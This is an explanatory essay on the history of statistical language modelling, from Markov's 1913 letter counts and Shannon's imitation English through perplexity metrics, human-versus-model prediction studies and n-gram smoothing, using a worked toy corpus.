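# From Markov Chains to GPT-2 and After: Machine-Written Text as Evidence About the Pace of AI Progress

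## How a machine writes by predicting the next word

A language model gives a probability to each possible next symbol of a text, given the text so far. For decades engineers used language models as small parts of larger systems. A speech recogniser, for example, can use one to decide whether a speaker said "there" or "their". A language model can also write, by repeatedly choosing a next symbol and adding it to the text. According to the eScience Center's *Language Modeling*, the underlying statistics go back to 1913, when the Russian mathematician Andrey Markov counted vowels and consonants in Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*. In the 1940s the American engineer Claude Shannon used similar statistics to compose imitation English. The results were mostly gibberish, and machine-written text stayed close to gibberish for a long time. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a neural network that could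 write several coherent paragraphs on one subject. Its successors power today's chatbots.

Machine-written text has often served as evidence of how fast AI is progressing because anyone can read a paragraph and judge whether it is any good. Readers disagreed about what GPT-2 showed. Some saw a sudden jump in ability, others a steady trend that the public had noticed late, and others little more than a gain in style. To judge between these views, one needs to know how such a system works and how researchers score it.

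### The loop

The procedure is the same from Markov's letter counts to the models of 2026. The program takes the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A token is the unit the model predicts, which can be a letter, a word or a piece of a word. The program picks one token, adds it to the end of the text, and starts again with the longer text. It stops when it picks a token that marks the end, or when the text reaches a set length.

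What changed over the century is how the program arrives at the probabilities. The simplest model looks them up in a table, using only the last word. GPT-2 calculates them from up to 1,024 preceding tokens, with about 1.5 billion adjustable numbers. (There are also several rules for picking the token, such as always taking the likeliest or drawing at random, and with GPT-2 the choice of rule turned out to matter a good deal.)

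Predicting one token at a time may look like a poor way to handle whole texts, but an identity from probability theory, the chain rule, connects the two. The probability of a text equals the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on everything before it:

P(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁ w₂) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". The rule is exact, so a program that can predict the next token after any beginning also has a probability for every possible text. The difficulty lies in the long conditions on the right. One would like to count how often a certain word follows a certain half-sentence, but Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of the standard textbook, point out that even the entire web is too small for this, because people keep writing sentences that nobody has written before. The crudest remedy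 is to forget everything except the last word:

P(wₖ | w₁ … wₖ₋₁) ≈ P(wₖ | wₖ₋₁)

This is a Markov chain over words, and it is small enough to build by hand. Suppose the corpus, the body of text that supplies the counts, has four sentences:

- the cat chased the mouse.
- the mouse ate the cheese.
- the cheese fell on the floor.
- the cat slept on the floor.

We treat the full stop as its own token and put a start marker in front of each sentence. The complete model is a small table of the probabilities that one word follows another. Each probability is the number of times the pair occurs divided by the number of times its first word occurs. "The" occurs eight times and "cat" follows it twice, so P(cat | the) = 2/8 = 1/4.

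| After | Next token, with count | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| start marker | the 4 | 1 |
| the | cat 2, mouse 2, cheese 2, floor 2 | 1/4 each |
| cat | chased 1, slept 1 | 1/2 each |
| mouse | full stop 1, ate 1 | 1/2 each |
| cheese | full stop 1, fell 1 | 1/2 each |
| chased | the 1 | 1 |
| ate | the 1 | 1 |
| fell | on 1 | 1 |
| slept | on 1 | 1 |
| on | the 2 | 1 |
| floor | full stop 2 | 1 |

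To write with it, the program draws random numbers between 0 and 1. Each candidate word gets a stretch of that line as wide as its probability. After "the", "cat" has the stretch from 0 to 0.25, "mouse" the next quarter, then "cheese", then "floor". The sentence has to open with "the". A draw of 0.61 gives "cheese". After "cheese" the full stop has the lower half of the line and "fell" the upper half, so a draw of 0.83 gives "fell". The words "on" and "the" follow automatically. Further draws of 0.12, 0.40, 0.33, 0.72 and 0.90 settle the remaining choices, and the program prints:

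the cheese fell on the cat chased the mouse ate the floor.

Every pair of neighbouring words in this sentence occurs in the corpus, and an English writer could have taken each step, but the whole is nonsense. When the program reaches "mouse", it chooses the next word based only on "mouse", so the subject and two verbs already in the sentence have no effect on the choice.

### Loss, perplexity and bits per character

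Researchers usually score a language model by checking how much probability it gave to each actual next token in a test set, which is text not used to build the model. They don't read anything the model writes. The surprise of a token with probability p is −log₂ p, measured in bits. A token with probability 1 has a surprise of 0 bits, one with probability 1/2 has 1 bit, and one with probability 1/4 has 2 bits.

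The test sentence "the cat chased the cheese." does not occur in the corpus. Its six tokens, including the full stop, have probabilities 1, 1/4, 1/2, 1, 1/4 and 1/2. By the chain rule, the sentence has a probability of 1/64, and the surprises add up to 6 bits. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) explains that this total is the smallest number of bits to which anyone with the same model could compress the text and still recover it exactly, and that practical coding methods come within a couple of bits of it on long texts.

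The loss, or cross-entropy, is the average surprise per token. For a text of N tokens:

loss = −(1/N) × log P(text)

Here the loss is 6/6 = 1 bit per token. Papers on neural networks mostly use natural logarithms, which give the loss in nats. One bit is 0.693 nats.

Perplexity undoes the logarithm:

perplexity = 2^(loss in bits) = e^(loss in nats) = P(text)^(−1/N)

For the test sentence the perplexity is 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely options at each step, although the actual number of options varies from one to four. A model that spreads its probability evenly over all 11 tokens of the toy vocabulary would have a perplexity of 11, and one that uses word frequencies alone would have a perplexity of about 8.2. Using a single preceding word lowers it to 2. Context also lowers perplexity on real text. For models built from 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal*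 and tested on another 1.5 million, Jurafsky and Martin report a perplexity of 962 with word frequencies alone, 170 with one word of context and 109 with two.

The toy model's score is misleadingly good because every pair of words in the test sentence happened to be in the table. "The mouse slept on the floor." is good English, but "slept" never follows "mouse" in the corpus, so the model gives that pair a probability of zero. The loss is then infinite, and there is no finite perplexity. Much of the work on later word-counting models went into fixing this problem.

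Bits per character spreads the same total over characters instead of tokens:

bits per character = loss in bits × (tokens ÷ characters)

perplexity = 2^(bits per character × characters ÷ tokens)

The test sentence has 26 characters, including spaces and the full stop, so the toy model scores 6/26, or 0.23 bits per character. Bits per byte divides by the number of bytes instead, and the two measures are nearly equal for plain English text. If a paper gives its loss in nats, dividing by 0.693 converts it to bits.

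Converting between perplexity and bits per character makes results easier to compare, since researchers report them in whatever unit is customary for the test. In its 2019 announcement of GPT-2, OpenAI listed a perplexity of 35.76 on one set of newspaper text and 0.93 bits per character on a set of Wikipedia text. A perplexity of 35.76 per word is 5.16 bits per word. If a word with its space takes five or six characters, that is between 0.86 and 1.03 bits per character, so the model did about equally well on both sets.

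### Why two perplexities are often not comparable

A perplexity means little without its unit. The same predictions, totaling 6 bits on the test sentence, give the toy model a perplexity of 2 per word but 1.17 per character.

Perplexity also depends on vocabulary. Many older models had a fixed word list and replaced every other word with one token meaning "unknown". If the toy model did this to its four nouns, the test sentence would become "the unknown chased the unknown.", the total would fall from 6 bits to 4, and the perplexity would drop from 2 to 1.59. The score would improve because the model would no longer have to predict which noun comes next. For this reason, Jurafsky and Martin allow perplexity comparisons only between models with identical vocabularies.

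Both problems affect the two standard test sets of the period. *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English* (Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz, 1993) presented the Penn Treebank. Language modellers used a cut-down version of its *Wall Street Journal* articles, with 929,000 words for training, 82,000 for testing and a vocabulary of 10,000. *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling* (Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues, 2013) released a test set of about 0.8 billion words of news, with the sentences shuffled and a vocabulary of 793,471. Because the two sets differ so much, a perplexity of 60 on one is not equivalent to a perplexity of 60 on the other.

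Neither the Penn Treebank nor the One Billion Word Benchmark is normal prose. The usual version of the Penn Treebank is in lower case and lacks punctuation, and *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models* (2016) judged it unrealistic for that reason and for its short word list. The One Billion Word Benchmark shuffles its sentences, so a model gains nothing from the previous one. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper on GPT-2, Radford, Wu and colleagues wrote reversible programs that undid some of the odd spacing and other artefacts in such test sets, which improved GPT-2's perplexity by 2.5 to 5 points.

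Dividing by characters or bytes deals with the difference in units, and many researchers regard the result as neutral. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) recommends bits per byte on these grounds. *Block-Recurrent Transformers* (2022) had already objected that the vocabulary is part of the model, so that even rescaled scores are valid only between models that share one. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, make the objection precise with untrained models, which give every token the same probability. With a vocabulary of V tokens such a model scores

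bits per byte = (tokens ÷ bytes) × log₂ V

A larger vocabulary cuts text into fewer tokens but makes each one harder to guess, and the two effects do not cancel out. Among untrained models, a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens scored best on English web text, and one of 117,000 scored best on Russian. The toy corpus is an extreme case: an untrained model over its 11 tokens scores 0.80 bits per character on the test sentence, while an untrained model over 26 letters, the space and the full stop scores 4.81. Whoever drew up the word list had already given the model information about the text before any training.

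The objection seems right, though it matters most when the scores are close. The safest comparison tests different models on the same text. OpenAI did roughly this in November 2026, when it published the losses of 13 of its models on one held-out dataset from its own code.

### Fluency and capability

Fluency is how much a text reads as if a competent person wrote it, whether or not it is true or sensible. Capability is what a system can do, measured by tasks such as answering questions, translating, or writing a program that runs.

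Even the toy model can give a less sensible sentence a higher probability. It gives "the mouse ate the floor." a probability of 1/32, while "the mouse ate the cheese.", which is in the corpus, gets only 1/64. This is because "floor" always ends its sentence in the corpus and "cheese" does so half the time. Both sentences are grammatical, and the table has no information about which things are food.

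A loss does not directly measure either quality. Ngo, Araújo and colleagues (2021), in *No News is Good News*, criticised the One Billion Word Benchmark because a model can do well on it by imitating the style of news articles, whether or not its statements are true. More generally, Schaeffer and Koyejo explain that the loss counts every bit of a correct answer, including those for format and wording, while a mark in a multiple-choice exam depends only on which option scores highest. For one of their untrained models, correct answers in the exam benchmark MMLU had an average loss of about 135 bits, of which about 95 were for producing any of the listed options and only 40 for producing the right one.

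They also looked at trained models of a single network design, which other researchers had trained with 85 different ways of cutting text into tokens. Lower loss correlated only weakly with better task scores. The strongest correlation, on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, was −0.30, which accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in scores. But these models were similar, and their scores differed by little more than the noise between training runs. The result is a reason not to read much into small differences in loss, but we can infer little from it about the very large differences between a table of word pairs and GPT-2.

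There is good reason to expect large gains in prediction to bring some capability with them. The blog essay *The Long, Strange Journey of Language Models* gives the example of a text that begins "What color is the sky? The sky is". A model that gives "blue" a high probability has learned a fact about the world, though it was trained only to predict text. Grammar is enough to predict many tokens fairly well, but others depend on a fact, a calculation or the thread of an argument. Once a model has learned the grammar, further reductions in loss presumably have to come from predicting these better. Neither the average loss nor a quick read of the output shows which tokens improved.

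The speed of progress is also hard to judge, because it looks different on different measures. When Chelba and colleagues combined several models on their benchmark, perplexity fell by 35%, from 67.6 to 43.8, but loss, measured in bits per word, fell by only 10%. Someone who plots perplexity over time will draw a different curve from someone who plots loss, and they may disagree about whether there was a jump. Someone who judges by reading the text may see only gibberish through a long stretch of progress, until the sentences begin to make sense. A sudden improvement in the writing therefore leaves open what has improved and how fast.

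## Markov and Shannon, 1913 to 1951: counting letters and imitating English

### Markov's count

On 23 January 1913 Andrey Markov presented to the Imperial Academy of Sciences in St Petersburg his analysis of the first 20,000 letters of *Eugene Onegin*, about an eighth of the poem. He had left out spaces and punctuation and classed each letter as a vowel or a consonant. *First Links in the Markov Chain* (Hayes, 2013) gives the totals as 8,638 vowels and 11,362 consonants, so a random letter from the sample is a vowel with probability 0.43.

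Markov then went through the text again and counted neighbouring pairs. If each letter were independent of the one before it, about 3,731 of the 19,999 pairs would consist of two vowels. He found 1,104. His counts give these probabilities:

| Position | Vowel | Consonant |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in the text | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| After a vowel | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| After a consonant | 0.66 | 0.34 |

The last two rows are a complete language model with two tokens, vowel and consonant. Knowing whether the previous letter was a vowel lowers the average uncertainty about whether the next one is from 0.99 bits to 0.76.

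Markov counted Pushkin's vowels and consonants mainly to check his theory, according to David Link's *Traces of the Mouth* (2006), and made no comment on what the figures meant for language. The theory concerned the law of large numbers, under which the average of many trials, such as coin flips, settles towards a fixed value. Mathematicians had long assumed that the law holds only for independent trials. Pavel Nekrasov, a Moscow mathematician with a theological schooling, had used that assumption to argue for free will. He reasoned that because crime statistics obey the law, the acts behind them must be independent of one another, and therefore voluntary. Markov proved in 1906 that the law also covers chains of dependent events. Pushkin's text gave him a real example, because vowels and consonants tend to alternate.

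Markov generated no text, and his table could only have produced a string of vowel and consonant marks. The closest he came was to write Pushkin's letters into a grid row by row and read them off column by column, which broke the dependence between neighbouring letters and gave him a sequence to compare with the poem. In *A Brief History of Markov Chains*, an informal timeline, the first text made by Markov's method is Shannon's, from 1948.

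### Shannon's imitation English

Claude Shannon studied how far a sender can shorten a message without losing any of it. Telegraph operators already saved time by giving E, the most common letter in English, the shortest code, a single dot. Further savings depend on how predictable the text is. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) set meaning aside as irrelevant to this engineering problem and treated English as a random process that emits one symbol after another. To show how close such a process can come to English, he made six samples, using more of the language's statistics each time. His alphabet had 27 symbols, the 26 letters and the space.

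The table gives the opening of each sample. The last column gives the average surprise per letter under the same statistics, with spaces counted as letters. These figures come from Shannon's later paper, *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), and are based mostly on published frequency tables.

| Statistics used | Opening of the sample | Bits per letter |
|---|---|---|
| None: all 27 symbols equally likely | XFOML RXKHRJFFJUJ ZLPWCFWKCYJ | 4.76 |
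| Frequencies of single letters | OCRO HLI RGWR NMIELWIS EU LL | 4.03 |
| Letter pairs | ON IE ANTSOUTINYS ARE T INCTORE | 3.32 |
| Letter triples | IN NO IST LAT WHEY CRATICT FROURE | 3.1 |
| Frequencies of single words | REPRESENTING AND SPEEDILY IS AN GOOD APT | 2.14 |
| Word pairs | THE HEAD AND IN FRONTAL ATTACK ON AN ENGLISH WRITER | not given |

For the first two samples Shannon used a book of random numbers, together with a table of letter frequencies for the second. He could have continued with tables of pairs and triples, but he found an easier way that needs only an ordinary book. To imitate letter pairs:

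1. Open the book at random, pick a letter on the page and write it down.
2. Open the book at another page and read until that letter turns up.
3. Write down the letter that comes after it.
4. Look for this new letter on another page, and carry on in the same way.

Common successors turn up more often than rare ones, so the book replaces the probability table. Shannon used a similar process for letter triples and for words.

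Shannon observed that the samples read like reasonable English over about twice the range used to construct them. In the word-pair sample, each word depends only on the one before, yet runs of four or more words fit easily into ordinary sentences. He called one ten-word run, "attack on an English writer that the character of this", not at all unreasonable. But the sample never completes a sentence. It moves from a frontal attack to the character of a point, then to a method for the letters, and stops at "an unexpected".

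Shannon concluded that a sufficiently complex random process would satisfactorily represent a source such as English. He couldn't take the experiment much further because, as he remarked, the labour becomes enormous at the next stage. Choosing a word based on the previous two requires finding that exact pair somewhere else. "On an" might turn up within a few pages, but finding a second "frontal attack" could mean searching a shelf of books. The clear improvement from row to row suggested that more context would produce better English, but in 1948 nobody had the means to check how far this would go.

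### The guessing game

Shannon also wanted to know how predictable English is when a reader can use all of the preceding text, but the frequency tables of the time stopped at three letters. In his 1951 paper he used people instead, because anyone who speaks a language has learned a great deal about its statistics without counting anything.

The subject guesses the first letter of an unfamiliar passage, trying again until the guess is right. The experimenter records the number of guesses, and they move on to the next letter, with all the text so far in view. One of Shannon's passages began "there is no reverse on a motorcycle". Of 102 symbols, the subject guessed 79 on the first try and 8 on the second, and only 8 took more than five guesses. The R of "reverse" took 15 and the V took 17. Mistakes were most frequent at the beginnings of words and syllables, where the text could continue in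 more ways.

These numbers carry as much information as the passage itself. Suppose the guesser had an exact double, who would make the same guesses in the same order. Given only the list 1, 1, 1, 5 and so on, the double could recover the text by taking their first guess for each of the first three characters and their fifth guess for the fourth, then continuing down the list. We can therefore use the list's statistics to learn about the entropy of English, the average surprise that would remain even for a perfect predictor.

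For the main experiment Shannon took 100 samples of fifteen letters from a biography of Thomas Jefferson. The subject could consult a dictionary and frequency tables. A similar test gave the subject 100 letters of preceding text, and there 80 of 100 first guesses were right. If qᵢ is the share of letters that took exactly i guesses, the two bounds on the entropy are

upper bound = −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ

lower bound = Σ i × (qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) × log₂ i

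A simplified case shows why there are two bounds. Imagine that a perfect guesser gets 80% of letters on the first try and the other 20% on the second. Every letter might have been an 80–20 choice between two candidates, in which case the entropy is 0.72 bits per letter, the upper bound. Or 60% of the letters might have been certain and the other 40% coin tosses between two candidates. Half of the coin tosses go wrong, so the guess counts are the same, but the entropy is only 0.4 bits per letter, the lower bound. The guess counts alone don't show which case is right. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) makes the related point that players name the most likely letter without estimating its probability, so the game can give bounds but no direct estimate.

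Shannon's bounds were 3.19 and 4.03 bits per letter with no preceding text, about 1.2 and 2.1 with 14 letters known, and 0.6 and 1.3 with 100 letters known. He summarized the result as on the order of one bit per letter. On that estimate, roughly 75% of English is redundant, meaning that the structure of the language determines it. His 1948 estimate, based on statistics over no more than about eight letters, was 50%.

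The bounds are uncertain, since they rest on 100 guessed letters and Shannon warned of considerable sampling error. He also smoothed the counts before calculating. Matt Mahoney, a data-compression researcher, gets lower and upper bounds of 0.65 and 1.24 from the raw counts, and 0.68 and 1.43 after crude smoothing. The lower bound strictly applies only to an ideal guesser, although Shannon's rough calculations suggested that the bound was loose enough in other ways to more than offset human error. He expected somewhat worse guessing on newspapers, scientific writing and poetry.

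Language models can now play Shannon's guessing game with far more context. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) used four models, with between 1 and 8 billion adjustable numbers, to estimate the entropy of text from the web. With 100 characters of context, the estimates were within Shannon's bounds. They kept falling slowly as the context grew to about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off. Poems were harder to predict, and their estimates did seem to level off. The team also followed one model through its training. It soon came close to its final performance with short contexts but improved much more slowly with long ones. So the figure of about one bit holds for a reader who can see a line or two. Shannon had allowed for this when he wrote that structure across paragraphs and chapters might raise the redundancy further.

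### People against language models

Players in Shannon's game got about 80% of letters right, but most letters in the middle of a word are easy to guess. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, ran a version with the tokens that GPT-2 uses, many of which are whole words. Sixty people worked through random stretches of web text, guessing each next token once and then seeing the right answer. Their 18,530 guesses were right 29% of the time. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 successor to GPT-2, was right 56% of the time on the same data. Even GPT-Neo-125M, an open model about a twelfth the size of GPT-2, beat every participant. Practice didn't help much. Seven people made over 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and still scored between 26% and 32%.

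The gap shrank considerably when the researchers counted only tokens that were complete words. They were unsure whether this was because people struggle with word fragments or because the filter removed many rare names, which models predict well.

A language model also learns to assign probabilities to all possible next tokens, not just to guess the most likely one, so the team tried to measure human perplexity as well. Nobody can give probabilities for 50,000 tokens, but the true token's probability can be calculated from how likely each alternative is relative to it. If a person thinks one alternative is half as likely as the true token, another is a quarter as likely, and nothing else is possible, the true token's probability is 1/(1 + 0.5 + 0.25), or 0.57. In each round, 54 participants saw a passage and two candidates, the true next token and one proposed by the smallest version of GPT-2,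 and rated how likely each was to be the real one. The scoring rule and the final calculation corrected for how the false candidates had been generated.

People again did worse than that smallest GPT-2, by well over half a bit per token. This second result is weaker than the first because it covers only 120 test positions, the players had just eleven levels of confidence to choose from, and some found the scoring hard to understand. Anyone who is badly calibrated also gets a high perplexity, however good their sense of the language. Still, the result is better evidence than an earlier estimate that put human perplexity at 12 per word. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that this estimate came from asking people how human various sentences looked and then extending a fitted curve far beyond the data.

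*Entropy of Ukrainian* (2026) is the newest run of Shannon's own experiment and the first in Ukrainian. Its background discussion accepts as settled that modern models predict text significantly better than people, but cautions that the models' training text may not represent a whole language.

GPT-2 predicted text better than people did, but in 2019 any competent adult still wrote more coherently. Shlegeris and colleagues note that a writer needs only one reasonable way to continue, whereas a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones, including names and facts that few people know. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that models may predict better because they store more general knowledge than a person can, and that a good predictor may still be bad at planning. A model can therefore pass the human level in prediction well before it writes as well as a person, so GPT-2's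 lower loss was no sign that it had caught up with people in anything else.

### Chomsky's objection and Pereira's reply

In 1957 the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that statistics of this sort could not explain grammar at all. He offered two strings of words:

- Colourless green ideas sleep furiously.
- Furiously sleep ideas green colourless.

Both are nonsense, but English speakers accept the first as a grammatical sentence and reject the second. Chomsky thought it fair to assume that neither string, nor any part of either, had ever occurred in English. He argued that any statistical model would therefore rule out both on the same grounds. Since speakers can tell them apart, he concluded, their knowledge of grammar must be something other than statistics of what they have heard.

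The argument is weak where it moves from "never occurred" to "equally improbable". Pereira (2000), in *Formal grammar and information theory*, identifies the hidden assumption that a model must give probability zero to anything it has not seen. The toy model in the previous section does this with "mouse slept". But a model doesn't have to take its probabilities directly from raw counts. Methods for reserving some probability for unseen events existed before Chomsky wrote, and Alan Turing and I. J. Good had devised one of the earliest.

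Pereira tested the point with a model of word pairs that passes through a small number of hidden classes:

P(next word | previous word) = Σ P(class | previous word) × P(next word | class)

The sum runs over 16 classes. The program finds the classes itself, adjusting them until the model fits its training text, here from newspapers, as well as possible. "Green" might end up mostly in a class that nouns often follow. "Ideas" would then get a reasonable probability after "green" even if the two words never appeared together in the training text. For a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the model also needs only about 320,000 numbers, compared with 100 million for a full table of word pairs.

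Pereira's model made the grammatical string about 200,000 times as probable as the reversed one, a difference of nearly 18 bits over five words. A very simple statistical model could therefore separate the two strings, so Chomsky's argument fails as he stated it. Sprouse and colleagues (2018), who take the linguists' side more seriously, concede this for these two strings. They calculated from three-word sequences that the original string is about 38 times as probable as the reversed one.

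But Pereira compared two orders of the same five words, which keeps length and vocabulary equal. When these vary, a long grammatical sentence full of rare words will often have a lower probability than a short ungrammatical one made of common words, so no single probability cut-off can separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Sprouse and colleagues also describe differences in how people treat the two strings that a ratio of probabilities doesn't by itself explain. Speakers read the reversed one in a flat voice, like a list, and have trouble remembering it even after several hearings.

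Chomsky also argued that no Markov chain with a fixed number of states can produce all the sentences of English and nothing else. Pereira's figure does not affect this argument. A writer can put one "if … then" inside another with no fixed limit on the depth. When a chain's next step depends only on the last few words, an "if" further back cannot affect whether its "then" appears.

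## N-gram models, 1970s to 2000s: counting longer phrases

Shannon stopped at pairs of words because finding longer matches by hand took too much labour. By the 1970s computers could do the searching. An n-gram model predicts each word from the n−1 words before it, using counts from a corpus. A bigram model, like the toy model above, uses one preceding word, a trigram model uses two, and a 5-gram model uses four. For a trigram the basic estimate is

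P(w₃ | w₁ w₂) = C(w₁ w₂ w₃) / C(w₁ w₂)

where C is the number of times a phrase occurs in the corpus. Engineers used such models mainly to rank sentences that another program had proposed.

### Trigrams in speech recognition and translation

IBM set up a speech recognition group in 1972, partly, as Jelinek recalls in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (2009), out of worry that customers would one day have no need for more computing power. Frederick Jelinek, an information theorist, soon took charge of it. Given a sound recording A, the group's program looked for the most probable string of words W. By Bayes' rule, this is the W that maximises

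P(A | W) × P(W)

The first factor, the acoustic model, is the probability of that sound if the speaker says W. The second, the language model, is needed to distinguish between words that sound alike.

In the first experiments, people read aloud sentences from a small artificial grammar, such as "Some matters rejected the radio during the capitol." The group had designed the grammar, so it knew P(W) exactly, and the perplexity was only about 7. Around 1978 the group moved on to IBM correspondence with a vocabulary of 5,000 words and needed a P(W) for real English. A linguist who had worked with the group had promised to "just make a little grammar", but never did. The group settled for trigrams, as the computer designer John Cocke had suggested.

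In 1987 the group began applying the same formula to translating French into English. It replaced the sound with a French sentence F and looked for the English sentence E that maximises P(F | E) × P(E), as if the speaker had thought in English and then translated into French. The group got the same sentences in both languages from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament. A reviewer who rejected the first results for a conference wrote, "The crude force of computers is not science."

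### Phrases missing from the corpus

A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 2.5 billion pairs, 125 trillion triples and about 3 × 10²³ five-word sequences. A corpus of a trillion words contains at most a trillion five-word sequences, or about one in 300 billion of those possible. Most of the missing sequences are nonsense, but many are ordinary English.

Even for triples of words, or trigrams, a large collection of text is too small. Rosenfeld (2000), in *Two Decades of Statistical Language Modeling*, reports that after every trigram was collected from 38 million words of newspaper articles, a third of the trigrams in new articles from the same source were still missing from the collection. The vast majority of the collected trigrams had occurred only once, too few times to show how common they really are. Like "mouse slept" in the toy model, a trigram outside the collection gets a probability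 of zero, so a speech recogniser will get it wrong however clearly the speaker pronounces it.

A rule from I. J. Good estimates how often new phrases will turn up without looking at any new text. *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling* (Goodman, 2001) calls this "really quite an amazing and generally useful fact". The estimate is the number of phrases that occur exactly once divided by the total number of phrases in the corpus, including repeats. The toy corpus has 26 pairs of neighbouring tokens, counting the start markers, and 10 of these pairs occur only once, so about 38% of the pairs in further sentences of the same kind should be new.

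N-gram counts from one kind of text also work poorly for another. According to Rosenfeld, a model built from one news agency's stories doubled in perplexity when tested on another agency's stories from the same months. For modeling casual telephone calls, 2 million words of call transcripts were much more useful than 140 million words of broadcast news.

### Smoothing

Smoothing takes some probability away from phrases in the corpus and gives it to phrases outside it. The IBM group's first method was to mix three estimates:

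P(w₃ | w₁ w₂) = λ₃ f(w₃ | w₁ w₂) + λ₂ f(w₃ | w₂) + λ₁ f(w₃)

Here f is a relative frequency and the weights λ add up to 1. If a trigram has never occurred, its last two words may have occurred together, and if they haven't, the last word alone still has a frequency.

This mixture has a weakness, which Goodman illustrates with "San Francisco". Because "Francisco" is fairly common in American newspapers, a model that falls back on single-word frequency will make "on Francisco" fairly probable, although "Francisco" hardly ever follows anything except "San". Kneser–Ney smoothing, from the 1990s, corrects this by falling back on the number of different words that come before a word, instead of how often the word occurs. "Tuesday" follows many different words, so it gets a good share of the spare probability, and "Francisco" gets very little.

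For word pairs, the interpolated version of the method is

P(w | v) = max(C(v w) − D, 0) / C(v) + λ(v) × N(w) / N

D is a fixed discount between 0 and 1, which researchers tune on held-out text. N(w) is the number of different words that precede w in the corpus, and N is the number of different word pairs. The weight λ(v) equals D times the number of different words that follow v, divided by C(v). The second term therefore distributes exactly the probability that the discount removed from the first. For trigrams, the formula uses counts of triples, and its second term is a similar formula for pairs.

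The toy corpus has 17 different pairs. "Floor" and "on" both occur twice, but "floor" only ever follows "the", while "on" follows both "fell" and "slept". Kneser–Ney therefore gives "on" 2/17 of the spare probability and "floor" 1/17. With D = 0.5, the probabilities after "mouse" become:

| Next token after "mouse" | Plain counts | Kneser–Ney |
|---|---|---|
| full stop | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| ate | 0.50 | 0.28 |
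| the | 0 | 0.12 |
| on | 0 | 0.06 |
| slept, and each of the six other words | 0 | 0.03 |

The sentence "The mouse slept on the floor" had an infinite loss under the plain model and now has a perplexity of about 3.1. The perplexity of the earlier test sentence, in which every pair was familiar, worsens from 2 to about 2.8. The change still helps overall on real text, because any passage of reasonable length contains unfamiliar phrases.

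Chen and Goodman (1998) compared the main smoothing methods on several corpora and found that a variant of Kneser–Ney consistently performed best. The choice of method also affects whether longer phrases improve predictions. With Katz smoothing, an older method, predictions got worse beyond trigrams because most longer phrases have counts of one, which the method handles poorly. Goodman found that with Kneser–Ney, predictions kept improving slightly up to 20-grams.

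### What larger corpora bought

Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues (1992), in *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English*, built a trigram model at IBM from 583 million words of news, office correspondence, legal depositions and other text. They tested it on the Brown Corpus, about a million words of varied American prose from 1961, where it needed 1.75 bits per character. Predicting the words took 1.61 of those bits, and the rest encoded capitals, spacing and the spelling of unknown words. One such word was "Khrushchev", which appears 68 times in the corpus but was missing from the model's 293,181-entry vocabulary. The standard Unix compression program needed 4.43 bits per character for the same text.

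People still appeared to predict text much better than the models did. Teahan and Cleary (1996), in *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models*, cite a 1978 experiment in which people bet on the next letter, which gave an upper bound of 1.25 bits per character, close to Shannon's 1.3. The comparison is rough because the texts and alphabets differ. But if the gap was half a bit per character, at six characters a word it came to 3 bits per word, or a factor of eight in perplexity. Brown and colleagues thought people probably predicted better than their model, and called the idea of the trigram "almost moronic" as linguistics. They expected a larger corpus to lower their model's figure, and hoped research on grammar and meaning would lower it further.

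The larger corpora came from the web. In 2006 Google Research's *All Our N-gram are Belong to You* announced counts from a trillion words of public web pages, with the motto that there is "no data like more data". The release listed the roughly 1.2 billion five-word sequences that occurred at least 40 times. That same year a blogger built a language model using the number of Google search results for each phrase as its count. In *using google as language model* (2006), going from three-word to four-word phrases helped about as much as going from two to three, but five-word phrases added little. The test text had only 1,557 words, so this result is weak by itself, but it agrees with Goodman's more careful measurements below.

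Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007), in *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, trained on up to two trillion tokens. Their largest model held about 300 billion n-grams. Kneser–Ney took too much computation at this size, so they introduced a cruder rule called Stupid Backoff. If a phrase occurs in the corpus, the program uses its relative frequency. Otherwise it drops the first word of the phrase, looks up what remains, and multiplies that score by 0.4. The scores do not add up to 1, so the team could not compute perplexity and instead judged the model by the quality of translations from Arabic.

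The measure was BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and counts short phrases that a translation shares with human versions. Each doubling of the corpus added roughly half a point or more when the new text was news or similar to the test material, but only about 0.15 points when it came from general web pages. At that lower rate, one more point would take nearly seven doublings, or about a hundred times as much text. Translation systems still benefited, and Schwenk (2008) describes training on billions of words as standard by then. But BLEU mostly rewards local wording, so these gains are weak evidence about whether a whole paragraph would be coherent.

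### The stubborn trigram

Jelinek's group had never liked its own model. Jelinek remembers being "sure" that a grammar-based approach would do better, and in 1987 the group paid for a large collection of English sentences with their grammatical structure marked by hand. But adding the parts of speech of the preceding words did not help. Decision trees, which use a series of questions about the earlier text, helped, but not enough to justify the complication. Jelinek's *Up from trigrams!* (1991) is subtitled "the struggle for improved language models", and Rosenfeld (1996) cited it for the remark that n-grams were "surprisingly difficult to improve on".

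In his 2000 survey, Rosenfeld expected little further improvement from more data. He cited an informal IBM estimate that bigram models stop improving after several hundred million words and trigram models after a few billion. Some fields already had that much text. He also found it ironic that the most successful models treated language as a string of arbitrary symbols. He suspected that n-grams had worked so well that they discouraged people from trying anything more ambitious.

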